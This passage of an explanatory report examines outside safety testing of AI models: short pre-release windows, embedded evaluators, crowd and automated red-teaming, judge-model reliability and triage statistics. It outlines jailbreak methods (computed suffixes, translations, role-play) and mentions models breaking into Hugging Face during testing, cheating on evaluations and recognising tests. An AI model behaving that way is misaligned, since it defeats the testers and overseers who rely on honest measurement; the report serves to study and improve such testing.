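Fifteen months later, in July 2026, outside testers had the same complaint about the industry as a whole. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some were getting days with a model instead of weeks. Testers also often shared a single connection to the model with a usage cap, so they reached the cap before they could finish a large evaluation.

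A short testing window and a shared connection compound each other's effects. As a hypothetical example, suppose a connection allows 2,000 test runs a day and four teams share it equally. Over four days, each team gets 2,000 runs, just enough for 200 tasks with ten attempts at each. A team with its own connection for 20 days would get 40,000 runs, twenty times as many. More staff or faster software would only help the teams sharing a connection reach the cap sooner.

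Exact figures for recent models are hard to find. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the public release in September 2026. NPR reported that SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule and then received only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

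SecureBio made its disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the same figure for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Four days with Astra was a fifth of the recommended time, but not unusually short for the industry.

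### Red-teaming after the product is built

When testing takes place also matters. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions and the other 15 as the formal study. Eleven participants described red-teaming that began after the software had been built, and four described red-teaming just before public release.

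By then, a serious finding could mean expensive rework and a late launch, so managers had a reason not to want one. One outsourced red-teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another participant's team broke into the system behind a weather-forecasting product and found that the defenders had no way to repair the weakness. The team's leaders ordered it to stop attacking.

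These accounts can't show how often this happens at OpenAI or Anthropic. The sample was small, the researchers recruited some participants through others, and more than half of the participants had under a year's experience. Participants worked on products such as shopping and social media tools, and several were university researchers. Frontier developers also test at least some checkpoints during training. Still, any company with a launch date has a similar incentive, and red-teamers may report fewer late findings if those findings are unwelcome.

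### Do shorter windows make testing weaker?

The case against short windows is easier to judge as a list of separate claims:

1. Testers need weeks to find some serious failures.
2. They cannot do most of that work before they get access to the model.
3. Better tools and earlier results do not make up for the lost time.
4. A shorter window therefore leaves more serious failures undiscovered when the company decides whether to release the model.

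Decent evidence suggests that some failures take weeks to find. It includes the GPT-4 anecdote, the British institute's timetable, and an argument by Charnock and colleagues that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. In that time, testers can use existing tests and simple attacks, but they rarely have time to design new methods or repeat a test that went wrong. In one direct example, a short testing window narrowed SecureBio's assessment of Astra. However, none of this evidence compares similar teams given different amounts of time with the same model, so nobody can say how many failures an extra week would reveal.

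Testers can do part of the work in advance. The AI Security Institute designs its experiments, reviews them and drafts its reports before it receives a model, so it can start testing immediately. It still has to adjust its prompts and tools to the new model. Preparation also works only for the dangers that testers expect, and new tests are slow and expensive to build.

Automation weakens the argument more for some kinds of testing than for others. The institute's automated tests take days, while expert red-teaming and human trials take weeks. But the institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and uses them mainly to find where slower tests are needed. In the formal interview study, 11 of the 15 people had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. That result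 is already dated, because Anthropic now has models conduct thousands of audits of other models. But people still have to interpret the unexpected results, and automated tests quickly reach the limit of a capped connection.

Testing during training is a better answer because testers can start earlier. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that its team saw several checkpoints of that OpenAI model, although this public summary doesn't give the number of days. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one the company will release. Starting earlier raises the same problem as the dispute over o3, because the model may change more after testing and some results may no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly even within a window of 20 business days.

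Earlier testing can also catch problems that a test of the finished model would be too late to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking a role inside AI companies, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model before staff began using it internally.

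Testers can also save time when a new model differs little from the last one, by concentrating on the differences. OpenAI did this on a smaller scale with GPT-4o, using weaknesses in earlier checkpoints to build evaluations for later ones. The approach works less well when abilities jump. On World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. Without its safeguards, it also set a new high score on a task that involved getting genetic sequences past DNA manufacturers' screening systems, though SecureBio judged the method inconvenient for a real attacker. Testers who assumed the new model was much like the old one could have missed both changes.

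A company can also give testers more useful time by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations, and SecureBio tested its biology safeguards after that release. The model answered 99% of safe requests but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best performers on the test refuse over 90%. Few people had access to the model when OpenAI could first have acted on these results. Had the first release been public, anyone could have used the model before the results arrived.

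Short testing windows are hardest to justify for a model that is much more capable than its predecessor, is released straight to the public and has had little outside testing during training. A week may be enough for a minor update. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise them. Even with an extra month, a tester may still not know how such a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

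### Why testers accept short windows

Outside testers have little power to ask for more time because companies give them access to unreleased models voluntarily. Chan said "you have to stay on their good side", and he thought this dependence led to short windows, limited connections and expensive tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms". He called for laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. In September 2026, NPR found no such laws. EU rules recommended that large developers use outside evaluators but did not require it.

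Testers can depend on developers financially even when they receive no money from them. METR disclosed that working with unreleased models and using AI companies' products for free gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It takes no other payment from them and chooses its own research methods. Requiring strict independence would shrink an already small field. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies they assess.

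Developers have reasons besides release dates to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers could leak trade secrets or details of how to defeat a safeguard, and that staff have to set up and supervise access. They suggest remedies from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and a dedicated liaison officer. These would reduce the risks, but the liaison officer and the secure systems would also take up some of the company's capacity.

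### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would offer similar access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, watch models develop during training and speak directly to staff. If the companies kept these promises in full, evaluators would no longer have to wait for a nearly finished model.

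When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September, it said many details were still undecided. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal was not exclusive and that Anthropic planned to announce other evaluators within weeks. Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding.

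Anthropic met the pledge quickly by choosing Accenture, but gave up some independence in the evaluations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it says pooled or government funding should eventually take over. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers said in a published letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Accenture had already agreed to form a group of 30,000 people trained on Claude, and it expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double in the coming year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

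OpenAI had tried a small version before the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

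A larger programme followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

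Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI would give it far more time than a normal pre-release test. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months, or roughly 85 business days, whereas SecureBio had four days on Astra. The Apollo researchers will be able to query checkpoints and see relevant code, data and training results. But the agreement limits them to particular claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and Apollo had not said when the work would start. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not merely because it is unflattering. OpenAI also agreed to let the evaluators publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which Apollo calls an essential part of the pilot.

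The programme falls furthest short of Altman's promise on access to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a problem in confidence.

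In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI linked the programme to a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger commitment. OpenAI said embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can already ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

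## Finding failures: human and automated red-teaming

More time and deeper access help testers only if they try the kinds of request that make the model fail. Users will send a new model far more kinds of request than any team can try in advance. Few people can recognise a dangerous answer in virology or cybersecurity, and they can read only a limited number of transcripts a day. AI models can now do much of the attacking, which saves a lot of labour, but people still decide which dangers to test for.

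### Red-teaming by a crowd

To search widely for failures, Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) and collected 38,961 attacks on models with up to 52 billion parameters. It asked the workers to make an AI assistant behave badly, suggested a few topics and left the rest to their creativity. At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, which gave two chances to catch a failure.

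Most of the workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. At those rates, all the attacks would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000 and taken up to 3,900 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Money was not the main limit on what the crowd found. Although Ganguli and colleagues called manual red-teaming expensive and possibly slow at scale, a large AI company can easily afford such a sum today.

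About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some people were much better at attacking than others. Paying by the task also encouraged quantity, but many similar attacks reveal little more than a few do. Some workers, for example, asked for an insulting term for a group of people, then repeated the request with a different group and first letter.

The crowd also missed some types of attack. The models' training data included Python code, but no crowd worker asked them to write a harmful program. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found that a model would produce offensive material when asked to play a malevolent character, and the crowd's data contained no attacks of this kind. Some workers asked how to make a bomb or methamphetamine, but Anthropic did not know whether these workers could tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

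Experts' knowledge is often narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) cites research showing that most company employees who do red-teaming have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law or ethics. It also warns that long exposure to harmful material can hurt testers and make them less productive. The workers in Ganguli's study mostly enjoyed the task, but they could avoid topics that upset them, which is harder for a specialist hired to test one dangerous subject.

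### How automated red-teaming works

Automated red-teaming usually involves three roles. An attacker model writes a request, the target model answers it, and a judge model grades the answer. The attacker uses the grade to write its next request, and the loop continues until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. People choose the harms to look for, write the attacker's instructions and define a failure. They also need to check the judge, because its mistakes can misdirect the search.

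The loop's main advantage is persistence. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, 200 attempts have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Few people would try the same attack 200 times. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave success rates for automated campaigns of 200 attempts, while OpenAI measured resistance to jailbreaks differently for GPT-5. Comparing the two companies' percentages directly could easily be misleading.

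Automated attacks are now a normal part of frontier testing. OpenAI says intensive automated red-teaming found universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, and that it used them to improve GPT-5.6's safeguards. OpenAI ran further rounds with its latest internal attackers before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can work on a similar scale. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* describes hundreds of thousands of attempts covering 7,826 harmful requests, many times more attacks than Anthropic's crowdworkers made in 2022.

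### A three-hour test of Llama 4 Scout

Setting up an automated attack can take a lot of work because testers normally write code to combine attack methods, ways of rewording requests and rules for scoring the answers. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (May 2026) claimed that an AI agent could cut this process from weeks to hours. The tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them and writes up the results.

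In a test on Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from 2025, the agent pursued 68 harmful goals through 674 attacks, which consisted of 7,727 trials. The whole process took about three hours, and the reported success rate was 85%.

That rate is probably too high, because it seems to include 152 refusals. The system recorded 573 findings from the 674 attacks (85%), but it classified only 401 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes. It classified the other 253 as refusals. That leaves 152 findings that were neither full nor partial successes, which is exactly the number of findings that the system rated low in severity.

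All three researchers work for Dreadnode, the security company that makes the agent. They used one model, Kimi K2, as both attacker and judge. Their target was easy, and 80% of attacks succeeded by the system's own count even without special rewording of the requests. They did not time a human expert on the same job, and they say a full test takes days rather than hours.

The agent plausibly still saves a lot of time on setting up and running attacks, since nobody had to write any code. But the three hours did not include a careful human review of the results. The triage team at the invented company in the worked example examines 40 findings a week, so it would need more than 14 weeks to review 573.

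Those findings came from only 68 goals, so many were probably different ways of eliciting the same harmful answer. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) measures output better, by counting the unique, validated failures found per unit of time. Experts also check a sample for false positives, and the paper measures how much each new failure differs from known ones.

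### Searches that learn from their results

The simplest automated test replays a fixed list of prompts, while an adaptive search uses each result to decide what to try next. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues at Microsoft Research, September 2026) compares the two approaches. Its adaptive program tries each of 12 risk categories once and then concentrates on those where it finds failures.

The program chooses categories by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance known weaknesses against unexplored areas. For each category, it draws a random number from the distribution

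Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

where n is the number of tests so far and f is the number that found a failure. It then tests the category with the highest draw. A category with 8 failures in 20 tests will usually draw between 0.2 and 0.6. One with no failures in 20 tests will usually draw less than 0.13, so the program rarely returns to it. An untested category can draw anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, so it still has a good chance of selection.

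In one run of 99 tests, the first failure came on the thirteenth test, after a first pass through the 12 categories found none. The program ran 58 of the 87 tests after the first pass in the two weakest categories. To avoid repeated copies of one successful prompt, it also instructed the attacker to vary features such as language, setting and format.

The adaptive search found far more failures than replay. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, replayed prompts produced failures 0% to 5.5% of the time, depending on the judge. Adaptive searches that started from the same collection of cases produced them 8% to 77% of the time, depending on the attacker and judge. The difference was largest for agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). Replay found almost no failures in the agents, while the adaptive search found many in every one.

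The choice of attacker explained about 74% of the variation in failure rates, the choice of judge explained 6%, and the particular pairing of the two explained the rest. The same target had an average failure rate of 58% when GPT-5.5 was the attacker and 13% when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was. A developer with a weak attacker could therefore have concluded that the target was much safer than it was.

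These percentages do not show how often ordinary users would encounter a failure, because the search is designed to return to weak spots. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they define failure broadly, to include made-up facts, misplaced confidence and refusals of harmless requests. When they started from standard tests of harmful behaviour, susceptibility to jailbreaks had one of the lowest failure rates of any category. Many of the extra failures therefore differed in kind from those the original prompts were meant to find.

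Adaptive search also takes time that extra computers cannot remove. A developer can run many searches at once, but each round of a search has to wait for the previous round's result and needs at least three model calls, one for each role. As searches grow, Zhang and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from writing prompts to retrieving examples, running the models and validating the results.

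### The coverage gap

A threat model is the set of harms, attacks and settings that a test covers. Automated attackers beat people on several standard tests, but Gaikwad argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) that these comparisons only measure how well an attacker searches a threat model chosen in advance. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population testers have in mind and the one that will use the system.

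The people who write a threat model rely on what they know, which today often means the English language, American or British law, and Western institutions. Tests based on that threat model rarely reveal harms that it omits. An automated attacker can try endless variations within the threat model but will not detect a missing category, because noticing the gap usually takes familiarity with the place where the harm occurs.

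Gaikwad compares this with the history of cryptography. Academic cryptographers long judged systems by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that almost all of it exploited faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment or human procedures, which better mathematical attacks would not have revealed.

Gaikwad checked whether a similar gap exists in AI testing by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English requests, but gave 35 to the 375 translated requests (9.3%).

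This was a small experiment by one independent researcher. Another model labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the ones in Yoruba. The 375 attempts were translations of the same 75 requests, so they provide less evidence than 375 unrelated requests would. Even so, a developer that tested this model only in English would have reported a perfect score.

The experiment also shows how useful automation is once somebody has noticed a gap, since it ran on a laptop in about two hours. The Microsoft and Dreadnode systems can both vary the language of an attack, but only because their designers thought to include that option. Gaikwad's weakest claim is that automation cannot widen a threat model. A developer could ask a capable model to suggest missing categories, and Gaikwad did not test how well that works. He accepts that he would be wrong if an attacker with an English-centred list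 of harms found problems specific to other cultures as often as local evaluators do.

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teamers concentrate on the model and neglect the product, the users and the organisation around it. They would involve lawyers, policy experts and subject specialists as soon as a company considers building a system. This would probably reveal problems that testing with a list of prompts would miss, but it would also require more experts, who are already scarce.

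### How instructions steer the search

Testers who agree on the threat model can still find different failures because of how their instructions are worded. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 examples of red-teaming, 38 of them manual. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words of rules and strategies.

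The researchers then took five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's from 2022, and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An automated attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them on five open models. Of the 22,500 total attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

Attacks based on instructions with examples of harmful behaviour succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without examples. Including definitions of harm lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 15.1%. More specific instructions raised the success rate for some harms but not others. On the large model GLM-5.2, attacks based on a general instruction about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time. When the instruction named a particular poison, the rate fell to 5.3%, probably because the model detected the danger and refused.

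Changing the kind of harm in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and changing the target model shifted them by a factor of 1.31. So if a red-team finds few failures, its instructions may be part of the reason, as well as the model. These estimates are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models. A single judge model graded every answer. Part of the effect of the examples and definitions may also be due to other differences between the sets of instructions they came with.

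All the attackers were AI models, so the results may not carry over to human experts, who might ignore a badly written brief. But the main patterns also appeared with a stronger, proprietary model as the attacker. Rewriting instructions costs almost nothing, so a company short of red-teamers should at least try several versions before buying more computing power.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose testers try 520 prompts, the size of a common benchmark called AdvBench, and the model gives no harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much this should reassure them. The calculation compares a worse model, which gives harmful answers at a rate p, with a better model, which does so half as often. After n clean results, the odds that the testers have the worse model are multiplied by

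[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

If p is 1%, testers who initially thought there was a 50% chance they had the worse model should lower that estimate to about 7%. If p is 0.1%, they should lower it only to about 44%. Cutting the odds that they have the worse model tenfold takes 458 prompts when p is 1%, about 4,600 when p is 0.1%, and about 460,000 for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers. Even that many clean results may mean little if the test doesn't resemble real use.

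A skilled attacker can provide the same evidence with far less testing. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign has a 90% chance of success against an unacceptable model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. If one such campaign fails, it provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts do for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. Kaur works for a security company, but anyone can check the arithmetic. A campaign that would succeed equally often against both models provides no evidence when it fails, and in practice developers rarely know these probabilities.

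### Estimating how many failures remain

Testers who find failures also need to know how many they have missed. They can't infer this from a steady failure rate. In one part of the Microsoft study, the average failure rate across seven searches hardly changed between the 225th and 285th cases. It settled at about 58%, so more than half of the tests were still finding failures, many of which may have been new.

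Capture–recapture gives a better estimate. Biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group. The share of the second group that has tags indicates the share of the whole population they caught the first time. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have used the same method to estimate the number of faults in large computer programs.

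As an invented example, suppose two red-teams work separately on the same model. Team A finds 40 failures and Team B finds 30, with 12 in common. Team A therefore found 12 of Team B's 30 failures, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failures, the total is 40/0.4, or 100. In general,

estimated total = (failures found by A × failures found by B) / failures found by both

The teams found 58 different failures between them (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain unseen. This number is uncertain because the overlap is small. If the teams had happened to share 8 failures instead of 12, the estimated total would be 150, and if they had shared 16, it would be 75.

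The method assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so their overlap will be large even if they have missed many obscure ones. Suppose the model really has 60 easy failures and 100 hard ones. Team A finds half of the easy failures and a tenth of the hard ones, and Team B is three quarters as likely as Team A to find any given failure. On average, they would get these results:

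| Type of failure | Real total | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 30 | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| All | 160 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The bottom row has the same 40, 30 and 12 as before, so the estimate is still 100 failures with 42 unseen, but there are actually 160, with 102 unseen. Almost all of the overlap comes from easy failures, which makes the teams look more thorough than they are. The company could not detect this mistake from the three counts.

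Other problems push the estimate up. If the teams divide the subjects between them, they will find few of the same failures, even if together they find nearly all that exist. False alarms also tend to appear on only one team's list, so triage should come before the calculation. Somebody must also decide when two different prompts reveal the same failure, and a strict definition reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

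*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method requires the number of defects found only by the first inspector, only by the second, and by both. A company that deletes duplicate reports to save its triage team time should therefore record who sent each one before deleting it.

With many testers instead of two teams, a company can use a formula published by the statistician Anne Chao in 1984. It estimates the number of unseen failures as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number that exactly one tester found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. If 30 failures were found once and 15 twice, at least 30 more probably remain. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses this approach in a different kind of search, treats the result as a minimum for what the same sampling process could eventually find. The estimate excludes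 failures that the process could not find. For example, the overlap between the attacks Anthropic's crowdworkers tried in 2022 could not have shown how many harmful programs the models would write, because no crowdworker had asked for one.

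## Triage: deciding which findings are real and serious

After a search, people have to work out which findings deserve an engineer's time. Some are duplicates or grading errors, and others describe answers that would harm nobody. Triage involves four judgements, which require different evidence and often different people:

1. Did it happen? Somebody reads the transcript to check that the model really did what the finding claims.
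2. Does it recur? Somebody repeats the request, because a model can answer the same request differently each time.
3. How harmful is it? On a dangerous subject, often only a specialist can tell whether the answer is correct and would help an attacker.
4. Who must act? A leaky classifier, a mistake in the training data and a weak sandbox are jobs for different teams, and some problems belong to people outside the company.

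A few repeat tests can easily miss a real failure. If a model fails in 5% of attempts, there is a 60% chance that ten repeats will all look fine. A team would need 59 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. Even a rare failure can do harm, because attackers can keep trying.

### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers often leave the judgement about harm to a grading model without defining harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Many of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on the one implicit in the grading model's judgements.

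To measure the effect of this choice, the researchers gave the same answers to eight graders. One searched for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", three were safety classifiers, and four used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with different sets of instructions. The answers came from two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which received all 520 AdvBench requests under each of two attacks. One attack, GCG, adds a computed string of characters to the request. The other edits the model's internals to make it less likely to refuse. The paper's first author also labelled the 1,040 answers to the GCG attack by hand, following a written rule.

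By those labels, GCG succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama-2 and 5.0% against Llama-3, a difference that could easily be chance. The graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), while OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The cutoff also mattered. For one grader that scored harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only the top score did. Large differences were more robust, since all eight graders rated the second attack as far more successful than GCG.

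Some of the disagreements were plain errors. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 answers that the human labels did not count as successes, and 32 of them appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Others were about what counts as harm. Asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two graders flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. Under the paper's rule, steps towards a weapon counted as a success even if they would not work, but fake news had to be believable enough to harm someone. Another team could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. The labels came from one person, who could not check every claim, so Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

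All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. The 112 disputed answers included 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled as successes. A triage team could therefore cut its reading by almost 90% by checking only the disputed answers, provided that the graders are usually right when they all agree.

### How well judge models agree with people

Judge models can agree with one another and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) draws on 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models gave under several kinds of attack. Four specialised judge models did little better than chance at separating harmful answers from harmless ones. On some types of request, the judges were almost unanimous but contradicted the human labels. On answers that all the other judges had got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

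The sample was unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the obvious refusals, which any judge can grade. The judges would probably do much better on an ordinary mixture of transcripts. But a triage team also works with answers that a judge has already flagged, so the result suggests that a second judge of the same kind would add little.

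Judge errors also make persistent attacks look more effective than they are. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would report about ten successes in 10,000 attempts against a model that never failed. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request instead of stopping at the first.

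Other tests have had better results. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared judge models with human annotators on 80 examples. On a five-point scale, judges and humans gave a final answer exactly the same score 86.7% of the time, slightly more often than two humans did (84.3%). According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

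For the most dangerous subjects, the best way to check an automated judge is to compare its scores with those of specialists. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three experts in chemical and biological safety to score 50 conversations for how well a model resisted pressure and 50 answers for how harmful they were. The experts, who could not see the judge's scores, agreed closely with one another, with correlations of 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harm, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, ranked the items in a broadly similar order, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. But on a 100-point scale it scored resistance 23.8 points higher than the experts did, and harm 18.4 points higher.

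The judge therefore rated the models as better defended, and their answers as more dangerous, than the experts did. The error about resistance is worse for triage because it was larger for the conversations that mattered most, at 40 points for those the judge called unsafe and 17 points for those it called safe. A team that sent experts only the conversations the judge scored below 50 could miss many that the experts would have scored below 50. Reading the lowest-scoring conversations first would avoid much of this problem, since the judge's ranking was better than its scores. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was a small and dated model by 2026, so a stronger one might do better, but a developer would need expert scores to find out.

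### Why most flagged transcripts can be harmless

Even an accurate judge model can create a lot of unnecessary reading when real failures are rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain real failures. Its judge model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 90 real failures and 495 harmless transcripts, so only about 15% of the flagged transcripts are real failures. At 15 minutes each, reading all 585 would take one person about 146 hours, or more than three and a half working weeks.

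The table changes one number in this invented example at a time.

| Change | Flagged | Real failures among them | Reading time | Time per real failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 585 | 90 | 146 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Judge catches every bad transcript | 595 | 100 | 149 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Judge wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 189 | 90 | 47 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Only 0.1% of transcripts are bad | 509 | 9 | 127 hours | 14 hours |

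Reducing false alarms saves far more time than catching the last few failures. The bottom row is the most worrying, because a safer model would take almost as long to check. The team would spend nearly two working days on each real failure, and its readers would probably pay less attention after dozens of consecutive false alarms.

A test on a balanced sample hides this problem. If half the transcripts were bad, 95% of those flagged by the same judge would be real failures. The 80 examples in *Chain of Risk* were balanced, so the good agreement there is weak evidence of how many false alarms a judge would raise in routine monitoring.

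The judge also misses ten bad transcripts, which are among the 9,415 it did not flag. Reading 100 random unflagged transcripts would take 25 hours and have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the ten.

### Rating severity

Once the team knows that a failure is real, it needs to decide how urgent the failure is. Models tend to exaggerate here too, judging by Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which Claude models search other organisations' software for security flaws. Claude rates the severity of each flaw, and the people who maintain the software sometimes add their own rating. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the flaws that had both ratings. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly.

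By May 2026, people had assessed 1,752 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved that rating. Maintainers usually know better than a model whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, although they may be reluctant to call their own software dangerous. If a model rates nine flaws in ten as urgent, its ratings give a triage team little help in choosing where to start.

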